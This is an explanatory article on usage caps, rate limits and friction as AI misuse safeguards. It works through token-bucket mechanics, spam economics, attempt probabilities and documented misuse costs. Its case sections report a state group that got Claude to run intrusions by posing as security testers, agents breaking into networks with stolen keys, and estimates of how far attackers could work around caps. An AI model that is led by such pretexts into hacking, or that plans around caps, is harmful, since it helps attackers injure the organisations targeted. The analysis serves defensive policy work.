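# Usage caps and deliberate friction as safeguards against AI misuse

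## What are usage caps and deliberate friction, and how do AI services apply them?

A usage cap limits how much one account may use a service in a given period. Companies that run AI models set caps for nearly all their customers. After a certain number of questions or a certain amount of generated text, the service stops answering until some time has passed or the customer moves to a more expensive plan. A cap over a short period, such as a minute, is called a rate limit. Deliberate friction adds time, effort, thought or cost to an action without preventing it, for example by making users solve a puzzle before they sign up or dismiss a warning before they continue.

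Websites used usage caps and deliberate friction against spam and password guessing long before chatbots existed. They attract interest as AI safeguards because a model can do harmful work in bulk as readily as useful work, and some people use models to write scam messages or break into computers. Misuse here means a person or organisation using a model to cause harm, or to break the provider's rules for harmful ends. Whether slowing everyone down also hinders the few who misuse models depends a good deal on how providers build the limits.

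### What providers count

Most people use a model through a chat app, while programmers usually use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model. A query is one request and its answer. Because a query can contain anything from a short question to an entire program that needs repair, providers count tokens as well as queries. Tokens are the units of text in which providers measure and bill model use, and each is roughly a short word or part of one. Providers can also count money spent, images, or minutes of audio.

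AI services usually apply several limits at once. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, its documentation for API customers, gives the example of a customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute, who could reach the request limit by sending 20 tiny requests. The limits cover periods ranging from a minute to a month.

A provider could also cap the number of agents running at once. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often with little supervision, so a single instruction can set off hundreds of queries. Published limits of this kind are hard to find. *Rate limits*, a page from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists limits of 300 calls a minute for creating agents that Anthropic hosts and 1,200 a minute for looking them up, but no limit on how many may run at once.

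A provider can count use separately for each account, each key (the password-like string that identifies a customer's software), each internet address or each organisation. Counting by address works even for visitors without an account, but a university or a mobile network can put thousands of people behind one address, and one person can switch between several. Anthropic and OpenAI both count API use by organisation. OpenAI also counts by project within the organisation, and states that it does not count by user. If a company builds a chatbot for a million people, OpenAI therefore counts the company as one customer and keeps no separate total for a scammer among its users. The reverse also happens when one person opens many accounts and gets an allowance for each.

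Anthropic's standard limits for Claude Fable 5.2, its leading public model, stood as follows in late November 2026:

| Customer tier | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Spending per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | $1,000 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | $200,000 |

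If an answer runs to 500 tokens, a bit under 400 words, the lowest tier in the table allows 200 answers a minute, or 288,000 a day. A month at that pace would produce about 4.3 billion tokens. The $500 monthly spending cap would cover that only at a price near 12 cents per million tokens, far below what providers charge for their best models. The spending cap is therefore the main limit for a small customer, and the per-minute limits mostly affect how fast the customer can reach it. Anthropic starts some new customers in an evaluation tier with lower limits, which it raises automatically as they build up a history.

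### How a token bucket works

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with the token bucket, a standard algorithm from computer networking. The "tokens" in the name are permits to send something, not units of text.

Picture a bucket that can hold at most *B* permits and gains *r* new ones every second until it is full. Each request costs *c* permits. When a request arrives, the server goes through these steps:

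1. It adds the permits that have built up since the last request. If the bucket held *b* permits and *t* seconds have gone by, it now holds *b* + *rt* or *B*, whichever is smaller.
2. It compares that balance with *c*.
3. If the balance is large enough, it subtracts *c* and passes the request to the model.
4. If the balance is too small, it rejects the request and leaves the balance alone.

Suppose the bucket holds up to 10 permits, gains one a second, and each request uses one. The bucket is full when a program sends 12 requests at the same instant. Ten go through, the server rejects two, and the bucket is empty. Four seconds later it holds four permits. The program sends three more requests, which all go through, and one permit remains. If the program then pauses for 20 seconds, the bucket ends up with 10 permits rather than 21, because anything above its capacity is lost.

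The two rejected requests come back with error code 429, the web's standard signal for too many requests, and often with a number of seconds to wait. The sender faces no other penalty and, by waiting, still gets every answer a little later. OpenAI supplies software that waits and tries again automatically, within limits. Unlike the textbook version, OpenAI counts failed attempts against the per-minute limit, so a program gains nothing by resending without pause.

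In any *T* seconds, the bucket lets through requests worth at most *B* + *rT* permits, which in the example is 10 + 3,600 = 3,610 requests an hour. The bucket size *B* limits bursts, and the refill rate *r* limits sustained volume. Anthropic warns customers that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which is equivalent to using a very small bucket. If the bucket in the example had held only one permit, the server would have rejected 11 of the 12 simultaneous requests, but the hourly maximum would have fallen only from 3,610 to 3,601. A small bucket therefore inconveniences someone in a hurry but barely restricts a program left running overnight.

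A simpler design is a counter that resets to zero at fixed times. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, however, a program can send 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. The token bucket avoids this by refilling continuously. Anthropic's monthly spending cap works like the simple counter. Service stops when the customer reaches the cap and resumes at midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, unless the customer obtains a higher limit before then.

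### Kinds of friction, and what friction is not

The mildest form of friction is a delay before a user's action takes effect. A confirmation prompt requires the user to confirm the action before it goes ahead. A warning adds a reason to stop, such as that the action is illegal or could hurt someone. These three measures mainly affect people who are paying attention, and a program can click through a prompt automatically.

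Puzzles meant to block automated programs often require visitors to pick out traffic lights in a grid of photographs. This works only if people find the task easy and software doesn't, which becomes less true as models get better at reading images. Identity checks require a phone number, a payment card or a passport. An honest user gives up a few minutes and some privacy, while a criminal may have to steal or buy a false identity. Per-token fees also add friction because each scam message costs money, whereas a flat subscription adds no charge for messages up to the cap.

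Friction affects users from their first action, whereas a cap has no effect until they reach the threshold. The two overlap in practice, since a user who exceeds a rate limit experiences it as a delay.

Other safeguards depend on what the user is asking for. A model may refuse a request because its developer trained it to decline requests of that type. A classifier is a program that flags requests, answers or account activity that look harmful, so that the provider can block them. A ban closes the account. All of these require software or staff to judge content or intent, and they can judge wrongly. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that an attacker can present a phishing email as ordinary outreach, or pose as a developer who wants to find and fix security holes. NIST concedes that developers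 may be unable to stop such requests without also blocking some legitimate ones.

A usage cap applies regardless of the content of a request, so wording that tricks a model out of a refusal does not get around it. For the same reason, it slows a fraudster and a translator with a deadline equally. Providers can combine caps with content checks, for example by lowering the cap for an account that a classifier has flagged.

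### Why providers set caps

Large models run on scarce and expensive computers, and most caps can be understood as a way to share them out. OpenAI gives three reasons for its rate limits: protecting against abuse or misuse, giving all customers fair access, and controlling the total load on its machines. All three concern capacity, because OpenAI's example of abuse is an attacker who floods the service with requests to overload it, which harms the service whatever the requests contain. Anthropic also cites preventing abuse, along with preventing accidental overspending and distributing resources fairly. It describes the low starting limits for some new customers as part of its defence against fraud and abuse, but doesn't specify which abuse, so it could mean unpaid bills, phishing campaigns or both.

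The details of the limits support the same conclusion. Anthropic's default input limit doesn't count recently processed text kept in a cache, because reusing it takes little computation. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can therefore send 10 million if four fifths of them come from the cache. There would be no reason to make that exception in a cap designed around harm. Both companies also reject traffic that rises too quickly, even when it is below the customer's limit.

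OpenAI raises customers' usage limits as they buy more credit. An organisation that has bought $5 of credit in total may use up to $500 worth a month. Once its purchases add up to $500, the monthly allowance rises automatically to $200,000. This is a sensible way to test whether a customer pays its bills, but it reveals little about what the customer is doing with the model, so a profitable fraud operation would pass.

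AI companies can limit usage both to curb misuse and to manage heavy use. On 28 July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, on top of the existing ones. The problems were mainly with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run software for long stretches. In an email to subscribers, reprinted by Stark Insider (2025), the company said it had found policy violations "like account sharing and reselling access", as well as customers who ran Claude around the clock. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. According to Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* (2025), one person on a $200 monthly plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model time.

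Anthropic presented the weekly limits as a way to keep the service reliable, and told VentureBeat that sharing and reselling "affects performance for everyone". Resale also matters for safety, because a reseller hides the real user from the provider, but the harm Anthropic described was to other customers' service. The following year it temporarily raised the limits as a sales promotion. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), subscribers on most paid plans got 50% more weekly use from 13 May to 19 July. A company would be unlikely to do that with a limit it regarded as an important barrier against misuse.

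So any protection these caps give against misuse is largely a side effect. That protection can still be real, but providers may not have set the limits with attackers in mind.

### Who recommends caps as a safeguard

Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made an early proposal to use caps for safety in 2023. *Deployment Corrections* discusses what a developer should do on discovering, after release, that a model is dangerous. The options it lists include limiting how often users may call the model, restricting particular users or features and, in the most extreme case, shutting the model down. The paper treats a cap as something to tighten in an emergency rather than a permanent limit on all users.

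NIST cites that paper in its voluntary guidance, which reached its second public draft in January 2025, but only where it advises developers to plan their response to new forms of misuse. The draft does not mention usage caps or rate limits. Its closest recommendation is to "place limitations on users and organizations engaging in misuse", which assumes that the developer has already caught them. In an appendix on chemical and biological weapons, NIST also writes that "basic API restrictions and user verification systems" can manage many of the risks by keeping out unsophisticated actors, but it does not specify the restrictions. NIST advises developers to rely on a safeguard only with evidence that it works, which would apply to caps too.

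The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its examples of safety measures include filtering model inputs and outputs and limiting early access to vetted users, but not capping each user's volume of use. GovAI's August 2026 survey of practice, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, groups safeguards into five categories: filtering of training data, further training after the main run, monitoring, access control, and tests before release. It has no separate category for usage caps, though they would fit under access control.

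The most direct recommendation comes from OpenAI, which advises developers who build products on its models to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each of their users, as protection against "automated and high-volume misuse". For users who exceed the limit, OpenAI suggests either a hard stop or a review by a person. It also suggests reserving bulk processing and automated social media posting for trusted customers. Per-user limits partly fill the gap left by counting usage for whole organisations, because the developer can see individual users where OpenAI sees a single customer. This is only advice, however, and OpenAI gives no figure for the limit.

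## Which kinds of harm can a cap reduce in principle?

How low a cap must be to prevent harm depends on how the harm rises with use. A spammer does damage roughly in proportion to the number of messages sent. Someone who tries thousands of wordings to get past a model's refusals needs only one of them to work. Someone else can piece together a secret from many answers that each reveal almost nothing. A cap barely affects a person who needs a single good answer.

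### Harm that grows with volume

Spam is a business, so how much of it people send depends on whether it pays. A spammer who sends *N* messages makes

profit = *N*(*pv* − *c*) − *F*

where *p* is the chance that one message succeeds, *v* is the value of a success, *c* is the cost per message, and *F* is the fixed cost, such as software, which the spammer pays however many messages go out.

While *pv* exceeds *c*, each extra message adds to profit, so the spammer does best by sending as many as possible. A cap limits *N*, which reduces the harm in proportion, and the business becomes unprofitable if the cap is below *F*/(*pv* − *c*), the volume needed to recover the fixed cost. Friction that takes money or time raises *c*, and once *c* exceeds *pv*, every message loses money.

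Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured these quantities for a real campaign. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and altered some of its messages so the links led to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. Over 26 days they tracked 347,590,389 pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted about 24% of them, the copied site received 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy products worth $2,731.88 in total. The site showed an error at checkout, so no purchases were completed.

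That makes *p* about one in 12.4 million and *v* about $98. Dividing the revenue by the number of emails gives a *pv* of $0.00000786, so the break-even cost is $7.86 per million emails, before any fixed costs. If the spammer kept only half of the revenue and the pharmacy took the rest, as was common, the break-even cost falls to $3.93. Kanich and colleagues put the price of hiring a spammer at just under $80 per million emails. At that price, this campaign would have cost nearly $28,000 and brought in at most $2,732.

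Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. The researchers inferred that its operators ran the campaign themselves, with almost no cost per message and a fixed cost of roughly two or three good programmers. A cap could work against such a business by limiting the revenue available to cover that fixed cost. Suppose the programmers cost $300,000 a year and the operators kept half the revenue. They would need to send about 209 million messages a day to cover the wages. Storm sent around 1.2 billion on active days, based on the researchers' estimate that they saw 1.5% of the network, so a cap would have had to cut its output by more than 80% to make it unprofitable. This calculation rests on 28 purchase attempts, and Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns.

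Caps also complement spam filters. A filter lowers *p*, and spammers have responded to better filters by sending more. A cap blocks that response.

The formula counts messages, but an AI provider counts queries or tokens. Storm's computers produced millions of different-looking emails by filling in templates. A model could write such a template in one query, so a cap on queries would limit the number of emails only if each victim needed newly written text.

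Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and each message takes 100 tokens. Generating a new message for each recipient then costs a tenth of a cent, or $1,000 per million messages, which is more than pharmacy spam could ever earn. But a scam that takes $1,000 from one recipient in 100,000 earns a cent per message, ten times the cost. Under a cap of $500 a month, like the one on Anthropic's Start tier, the scammer could send 500,000 messages, defraud five people and make $4,500 before fixed costs. The cap limits the number of victims, but the scam is still profitable unless its fixed costs exceed $4,500 a month.

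### One success among many tries

Other kinds of misuse are more like guessing a combination. A person may rephrase a forbidden request until the model answers it, or have the model write one attack program after another until one works. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.001, it rises as follows:

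| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,500 | 92% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Suppose an attacker makes *n* independent tries, each with a probability *p* of 1 in 1,000 of succeeding. When *n* is small, the chance of at least one success is close to *n* times *p*, so halving the cap nearly halves the risk. But halving a cap from 5,000 to 2,500 tries still leaves the attacker with a 92% chance. To reduce the risk much, a cap has to be well below 1/*p*, which is 1,000 tries in this example, and a provider rarely knows *p*.

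When an attacker's overall chance of success is low, a tighter cap and a better filter are interchangeable. An attacker with 100 tries, each with a probability of success *p* = 0.001, has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. So does an attacker with 1,000 tries against a filter that has cut *p* to 0.0001. A provider with a mediocre filter can therefore make up for it with a low cap, though a low cap also inconveniences honest users.

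The count has to include every try the attacker makes, across all days and accounts. With a cap of 50 tries a day, the attacker's chance of success is 4.9% on the first day, but it rises to 63% by day 20, after 1,000 tries.

Real tries are often not independent. Someone working through the combinations on a three-digit lock never repeats one, so 1,000 tries guarantee success. An attacker who learns from failures can do better still, by developing the wording that got a half-helpful answer. In both cases *p* rises with repeated tries, so the formula makes a cap look safer than it is.

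Tries can also fail together, because the model may be unable to do the task however often someone asks. Suppose there is a 50% chance of that, and that otherwise each try succeeds with probability 0.002. The average chance of success per try is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is now only 43%. For 50 tries it is 4.8%, almost the same as before. Cutting the allowance from 1,000 to 50 therefore prevents less than the formula suggests.

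The attacker also has to recognise which attempts work. An attack program either works on a test machine or doesn't, so software can check thousands of versions. A faulty chemical procedure may look convincing, and testing it takes materials, skill and time. If testing is the slow step, a cap on queries adds little delay.

### Small disclosures that add up

Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes an employer that pays for its staff's health care and sees how many of them are having cancer treatment. A single total identifies nobody, but if the total goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer can compare it with the previous one and guess that the new employee is having treatment.

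In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how much an attacker can learn this way. In a simple example, a database holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each of *m* people, such as whether they have a certain illness. It answers only counting questions, such as how many people in their forties have the illness, and adds a small error to each answer. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues, 2020) explains two ways to recover the secrets.

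The slow way is to ask about every possible group of the *m* people, which takes 2ᵐ questions, and then pick any list of secrets that fits all the answers. If no answer is off by more than 5% of *m*, the list will be right for at least 80% of the people, because a list with more mistakes would give a clearly wrong total for at least one of the groups. Even for 100 people, this takes about a million trillion trillion questions, so no cap is needed to stop it.

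The fast way is to ask a number of random questions roughly proportional to *m*, then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find secrets that fit the answers. This works if the errors in the answers are well below the square root of *m*, which is 100 for a database of 10,000 people. A cap far below *m* would block this attack but would not protect everyone, because two accurate answers can be enough to expose one person, as in the employer's case.

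Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting data, gives a firmer guarantee. The database adds random noise to each answer. It meets the standard at level ε if, for any two versions of the data that differ in one person's record, no answer is more than e^ε times as likely under one version as under the other (e ≈ 2.718). When ε is small, each answer reveals little about any individual. At ε = 0.1, the ratio is at most about 1.105.

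When someone asks *k* questions and the noise in each answer is independent, the ratios multiply, so the combined ratio can reach exp(ε)^*k*, or exp(*k*ε). Under this basic composition rule, *k* answers at level ε together give a guarantee at level *k*ε. NIST presents the same rule as a sum of potential privacy harms across releases.

Suppose an outsider puts the chance that you have the illness at 1%. After ten answers at ε = 0.1, the total ε is 1, and the outsider's estimate can rise to at most 2.7%. After 50 answers the total is 5, and the estimate could reach 60%. Designers treat this total as a privacy budget. They can stay within it by allowing fewer answers or adding more noise to each. Under the basic rule, allowing twice as many answers requires doubling the scale of the noise.

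Steinke proves that nobody can improve the basic rule if it has to cover every possible set of answers. But the worst sets are extremely rare. In Steinke's example, all *k* random errors must be positive, and the probability of that is 1 in 2ᵏ. A designer who accepts a tiny chance of failure can prove that leakage grows more slowly. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) derives the exact guarantee for that case.

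A limit on answers can have a provable effect only if each answer has the right amount of noise, the count includes the answers given to everyone who might pool them, and the privacy budget never refills. If a budget of ε = 1 renews every month, the guarantee after a year is ε = 12, which is practically worthless.

Chatbots don't normally add such noise to their answers. Illicit distillation, training one model on another's answers collected in bulk without permission, also depends on accumulation, so a cap can slow it. But the composition rule doesn't measure how much of a model's ability can be copied from 10,000 of its answers.

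### When one answer is enough

A cap is useless when *p*, the chance that a single query succeeds, is close to 1. If a model answers a dangerous question correctly nine times in ten, two queries have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and even a cap of one query leaves a 90% chance. Only a cap of zero would prevent the harm. The user might request a way to make a poison, a fake nude picture of a classmate, or a short program that wipes a company's files. For such requests, the provider has to rely on refusals, classifiers and checks on who gets access.

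The same applies once one person finds something others can copy. An attacker may need 2,000 tries to get a working attack program out of a model. If the attacker then publishes the program, thousands of people can run it without querying the model.

### Attackers who work at scale and attackers who pick a target

A given cost deters some attackers far more than others. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research classifies attacks by how their cost grows with the number of victims. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of targets adds very little cost. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* gives the example of phishing, where sending 10 million emails costs barely more than sending 5 million once the attacker has the equipment. In a targeted attack, each victim takes separate effort, so doubling the number of targets doubles the cost.

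*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares two imaginary criminals: Carl, who sends spam, and Klara, who spends an hour on each target. With Klara's time valued at the minimum wage, Carl can reach 350 million people for $2,800, while Klara can reach 386. To earn as much as Carl, Klara has to make about 900,000 times as much as he does from each person she approaches.

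Klara gains relatively little by being more convincing. In an experiment Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. The remaining factor of about 200,000 has to come from choosing richer victims. She therefore needs wealth to be concentrated among few people, and she needs to be able to tell from outside who they are. According to Herley, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so Klara ignores nearly everyone.

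For the same reason, Klara can tolerate a lot of friction. If one in ten of her targets loses $50,000, each target is worth $5,000 to her on average, and a measure that costs her $10 per target takes away 0.2% of that. Carl can't afford even a hundredth of a cent per message, because that would come to $100 per million messages, nearly 13 times what the pharmacy spam earned. A person who writes 50 emails a day would pay half a cent a day. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley points out that any cost that recurs with each target makes an attack unscalable, and suggests that small charges, an old proposal against spam, may be worth considering for other mass attacks.

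Herley limits this argument to criminals who want money. They have to turn access into cash, which is often the hardest part, because banks can reverse most transfers and few people are willing to pass on stolen funds. An attacker who wants to humiliate a celebrity succeeds as soon as they get into the account. The attack brings in no revenue to compare with its cost, so the profit formula gives no point at which the attacker should stop. These attackers still have limited time and money, but a few extra dollars or hours are unlikely to deter a determined one.

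Language models can do much of Klara's work, which makes her harder to distinguish from Carl. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses the example of pet names. A dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than they are worth. That conclusion depends on the price of research. If a model could research a target and write the message for 20 cents, compared with $7.25 for an hour of Klara's time, $2,800 would reach 14,000 people.

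Usage caps are most useful against semi-automated fraud that targets thousands of people individually. This fraud uses the model for every victim, whereas a spammer can reuse one template and a criminal with a single rich target may need few queries. Herley notes that the advance-fee scam, in which a stranger promises a fortune in return for a payment, starts with mass email and then turns into laborious manipulation of those who reply. If a model handles those conversations, a cap limits how many it can keep going.

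### Delay and prevention

Most caps refill, so they slow people down without stopping them. A project that needs 10,000 queries takes 20 days under a cap of 500 a day. The cap prevents the harm only if the attacker gives up, runs out of money or gets caught before then. An allowance that never refilled could prevent it outright, as a privacy budget does, but paying customers are unlikely to accept a lifetime limit on queries.

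Delay can still reduce harm when the attacker's opportunity expires. A fake story about a candidate is worth much less the day after the election, and a stolen password stops working once its owner changes it. Delay also hurts attackers with running costs. In the profit formula, *F* often includes monthly wages and server rent, so an attacker whose daily volume falls by half loses half the income but still has to pay both.

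Whether delay helps defenders catch someone depends on how they detect misuse. Kanich and colleagues checked Storm's hijacked computers against a public blocklist of machines that send spam. Of those that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point, most of them before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam. The other listed machines appeared after a median of 1.5 hours. In that time, a machine sending 1,000 emails an hour would send 1,500, and one limited to 100 an hour would send 150.

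But this assumes that the slower machine is added to the list just as quickly. If the list's operators react after a certain number of complaints, the slower machine lasts ten times as long and sends the same total. If they look for sudden bursts, they may not notice it at all. A rate limit therefore helps most when detection happens on a fixed schedule, such as when staff review new accounts every morning. Even then, someone has to act on what is detected, and many email providers in the study seemed to ignore the blocklist.

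Delay does little good when nobody uses the extra time and the result keeps its value. For example, a recipe for a nerve agent is just as dangerous if someone obtains it a month later.

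## How much use of an AI model do real misuses need?

Threat reports and security tests now give rough figures for how much attackers use AI models. A small paying customer's allowance is a fair comparison. Anthropic's Start tier, for example, caps spending at $500 a month and allows up to 4,000 requests and 100,000 output tokens a minute.

Most documented misuse would fit within the $500 allowance, often with plenty to spare.

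### Break-ins run by AI agents

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts against roughly 30 organisations, a handful of which succeeded. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs for several copies of the model, and these copies did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

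At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, at several per second. No person could work that fast, but a paid account easily allows it. Five requests a second would be 300 a minute, or 7.5% of the Start tier's request limit. The output limit would be tighter, allowing an average of 333 tokens per answer, or roughly 250 words. An agent that mostly issues short commands might stay below that, and the group had more than one account. Anthropic's report gives no total for requests or tokens, so outsiders can't work out whether a monthly cap would have stopped the campaign.

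A rate limit that doubled Claude's hours would still have left the attackers with only minutes of work. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract a database, and the human work took five to twenty minutes. Herley's targeted attacker, by contrast, spends an hour of her own time on each victim.

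The campaign's sustained high volume also helped the defenders, because it eventually triggered detection. A tight cap might have slowed the campaign without stopping it and made it harder to detect.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they aren't typical. For the break-ins, the report gives the time taken, which was short, and the number of victims, but almost no request counts. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens, from more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly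 four days. A lone French-speaking activist went after 42 targets, mostly connected to European politics, and broke into at least 14.

Some of these attackers used stolen API keys. The activist worked for a month entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. A stolen key is subject to the usage cap on its owner's account. If the owner is a large company with a $200,000 monthly limit, a few hundred dollars of extra use may not stand out on the bill.

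### What it costs to break into a hardened network

The best cost figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models. Its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, is Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers did not plant a way in, although they had done so in an earlier range. Each model started on an attacker's machine with access to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems without human help.

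*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

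The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra averages about 79,000 tokens a minute. That would fit within the Start tier's output limit even if every token were output, and an agent usually reads far more than it writes. The $500 monthly cap would cover two such runs, and a third would exceed it by $4. A provider would have to set the cap below $50 a month to rule out even the fastest run.

Even then, the cap might only interrupt the attack. With a cap of $50 a month, a $168 run would finish in the fourth month. Agents can resume after a pause if they keep notes, and both the espionage group of 2025 and a Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's 2026 report kept records that let them continue campaigns across sessions. But by the fourth month, the target may have fixed the flaw or changed its passwords.

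The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect public use. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to respond to an attack. AISI had switched off one group of Windows defences for technical reasons, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A router error also let the models pose as machines inside the network, which gave them a better start than AISI intended. The network ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely partly on cloud services.

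So $168 is not an estimate of what it would cost to break into a real company, where a security team might stop the attack or make it much more expensive. But AISI notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

The run cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, the three-hour cloud takeover would have cost $33 and the 34-hour theft of login tokens $371. The campaign against AI companies would have cost about $1,050 if one agent had worked for four days without a break. Only that last figure exceeds $500. These figures are rough guesses, because the attackers used different models and often ran several agents at once.

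### Searching for unknown flaws

Attackers who look for new software flaws use models more heavily. The Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, had Claude study network security devices around the clock, with thousands of calls to a decompiler, a tool that turns finished programs back into something closer to readable code. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

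Anthropic gives no cost for that work, but OpenAI has published the cost of a defensive project. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes a single run that confirmed and wrote fixes for 948 flaws in the Linux operating system, each of which would let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, and would have taken 200 years under a $500 monthly cap.

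A cap on that scale therefore prevents one customer from searching all of Linux for flaws. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and finding one at the average cost would take less than three months.

Prices are also falling quickly. Xint, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, tested seven public models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the flaw could not be found in May 2026, cost $43 to find in July and cost $4.24 in September. Xint knew the flaw was there, and finding a flaw is only part of an attack, but at the September price a $500 cap would have allowed 117 such searches.

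Better models also need fewer attempts. On The Last Ones, the easier AISI range with a planted way in, AISI reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. At those rates, an attacker would need an average of 3.3 attempts per success with GPT-5.5 and 1.7 with the newer Mythos Preview. A cap set in dollars or tokens therefore allows more harm with each generation of models unless the provider keeps lowering it.

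### What a token cap would take away

AISI has also measured how success at hacking tasks depends on the number of tokens a model may use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with Irregular, a security company, in which AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

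success with *T* tokens = success with *T*₀ tokens + *g* × log₂(*T*/*T*₀)

Here *g* is the gain from one doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that might solve 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A 25-fold increase is 4.64 doublings, which makes *g* about 5.4 percentage points. The formula then gives these results:

| Tokens per attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 50 million | 30% |
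| 25 million | 25% |
| 12.5 million | 19% |
| 6.25 million | 14% |
| 2 million | 5% |

Halving the budget from 50 million to 25 million lowers the attacker's success rate by only about 5 percentage points, but it also halves what an honest heavy user can do. To bring that rate back down to 5%, the provider would have to cut the budget by 96%.

A moderate cap would still block the hardest tasks. Models solved around 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and AISI has since found that the latest models score even higher with more than 100 million. But even with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so a $500 monthly cap would cover about 50 average attempts.

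AISI's budgets apply to a single attempt, whereas a provider's cap applies to an account over a period. An attacker who reaches a monthly cap in March can continue in April, so the table overstates how much a cap that resets would reduce what attackers can do. The table is closer to showing the effect of a lifetime limit.

A bigger budget isn't always better for the attacker. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. With a tiny budget almost nothing works, and with a huge one the attacker keeps paying for attempts that went wrong hours earlier. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew. A cap below the budget where this cost is lowest makes each success more expensive, but a higher cap does little to hinder an attacker who chooses budgets sensibly.

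The evidence is strongest for hacking. AISI warns that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that the pattern may not hold for every kind of software engineering. In its later tests, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved results on public software engineering benchmarks by about 25%.

### Influence campaigns

Propaganda takes far less model use than hacking. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign and an Iranian one (The Record, October 2026). The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. At 1,000 tokens per article, all of them would fit within one minute's output allowance on the Start tier and would cost about a dollar at $10 per million tokens.

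The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Faking a document may take a few queries and some revision, so any cap low enough to prevent it would be too low for paying customers to accept.

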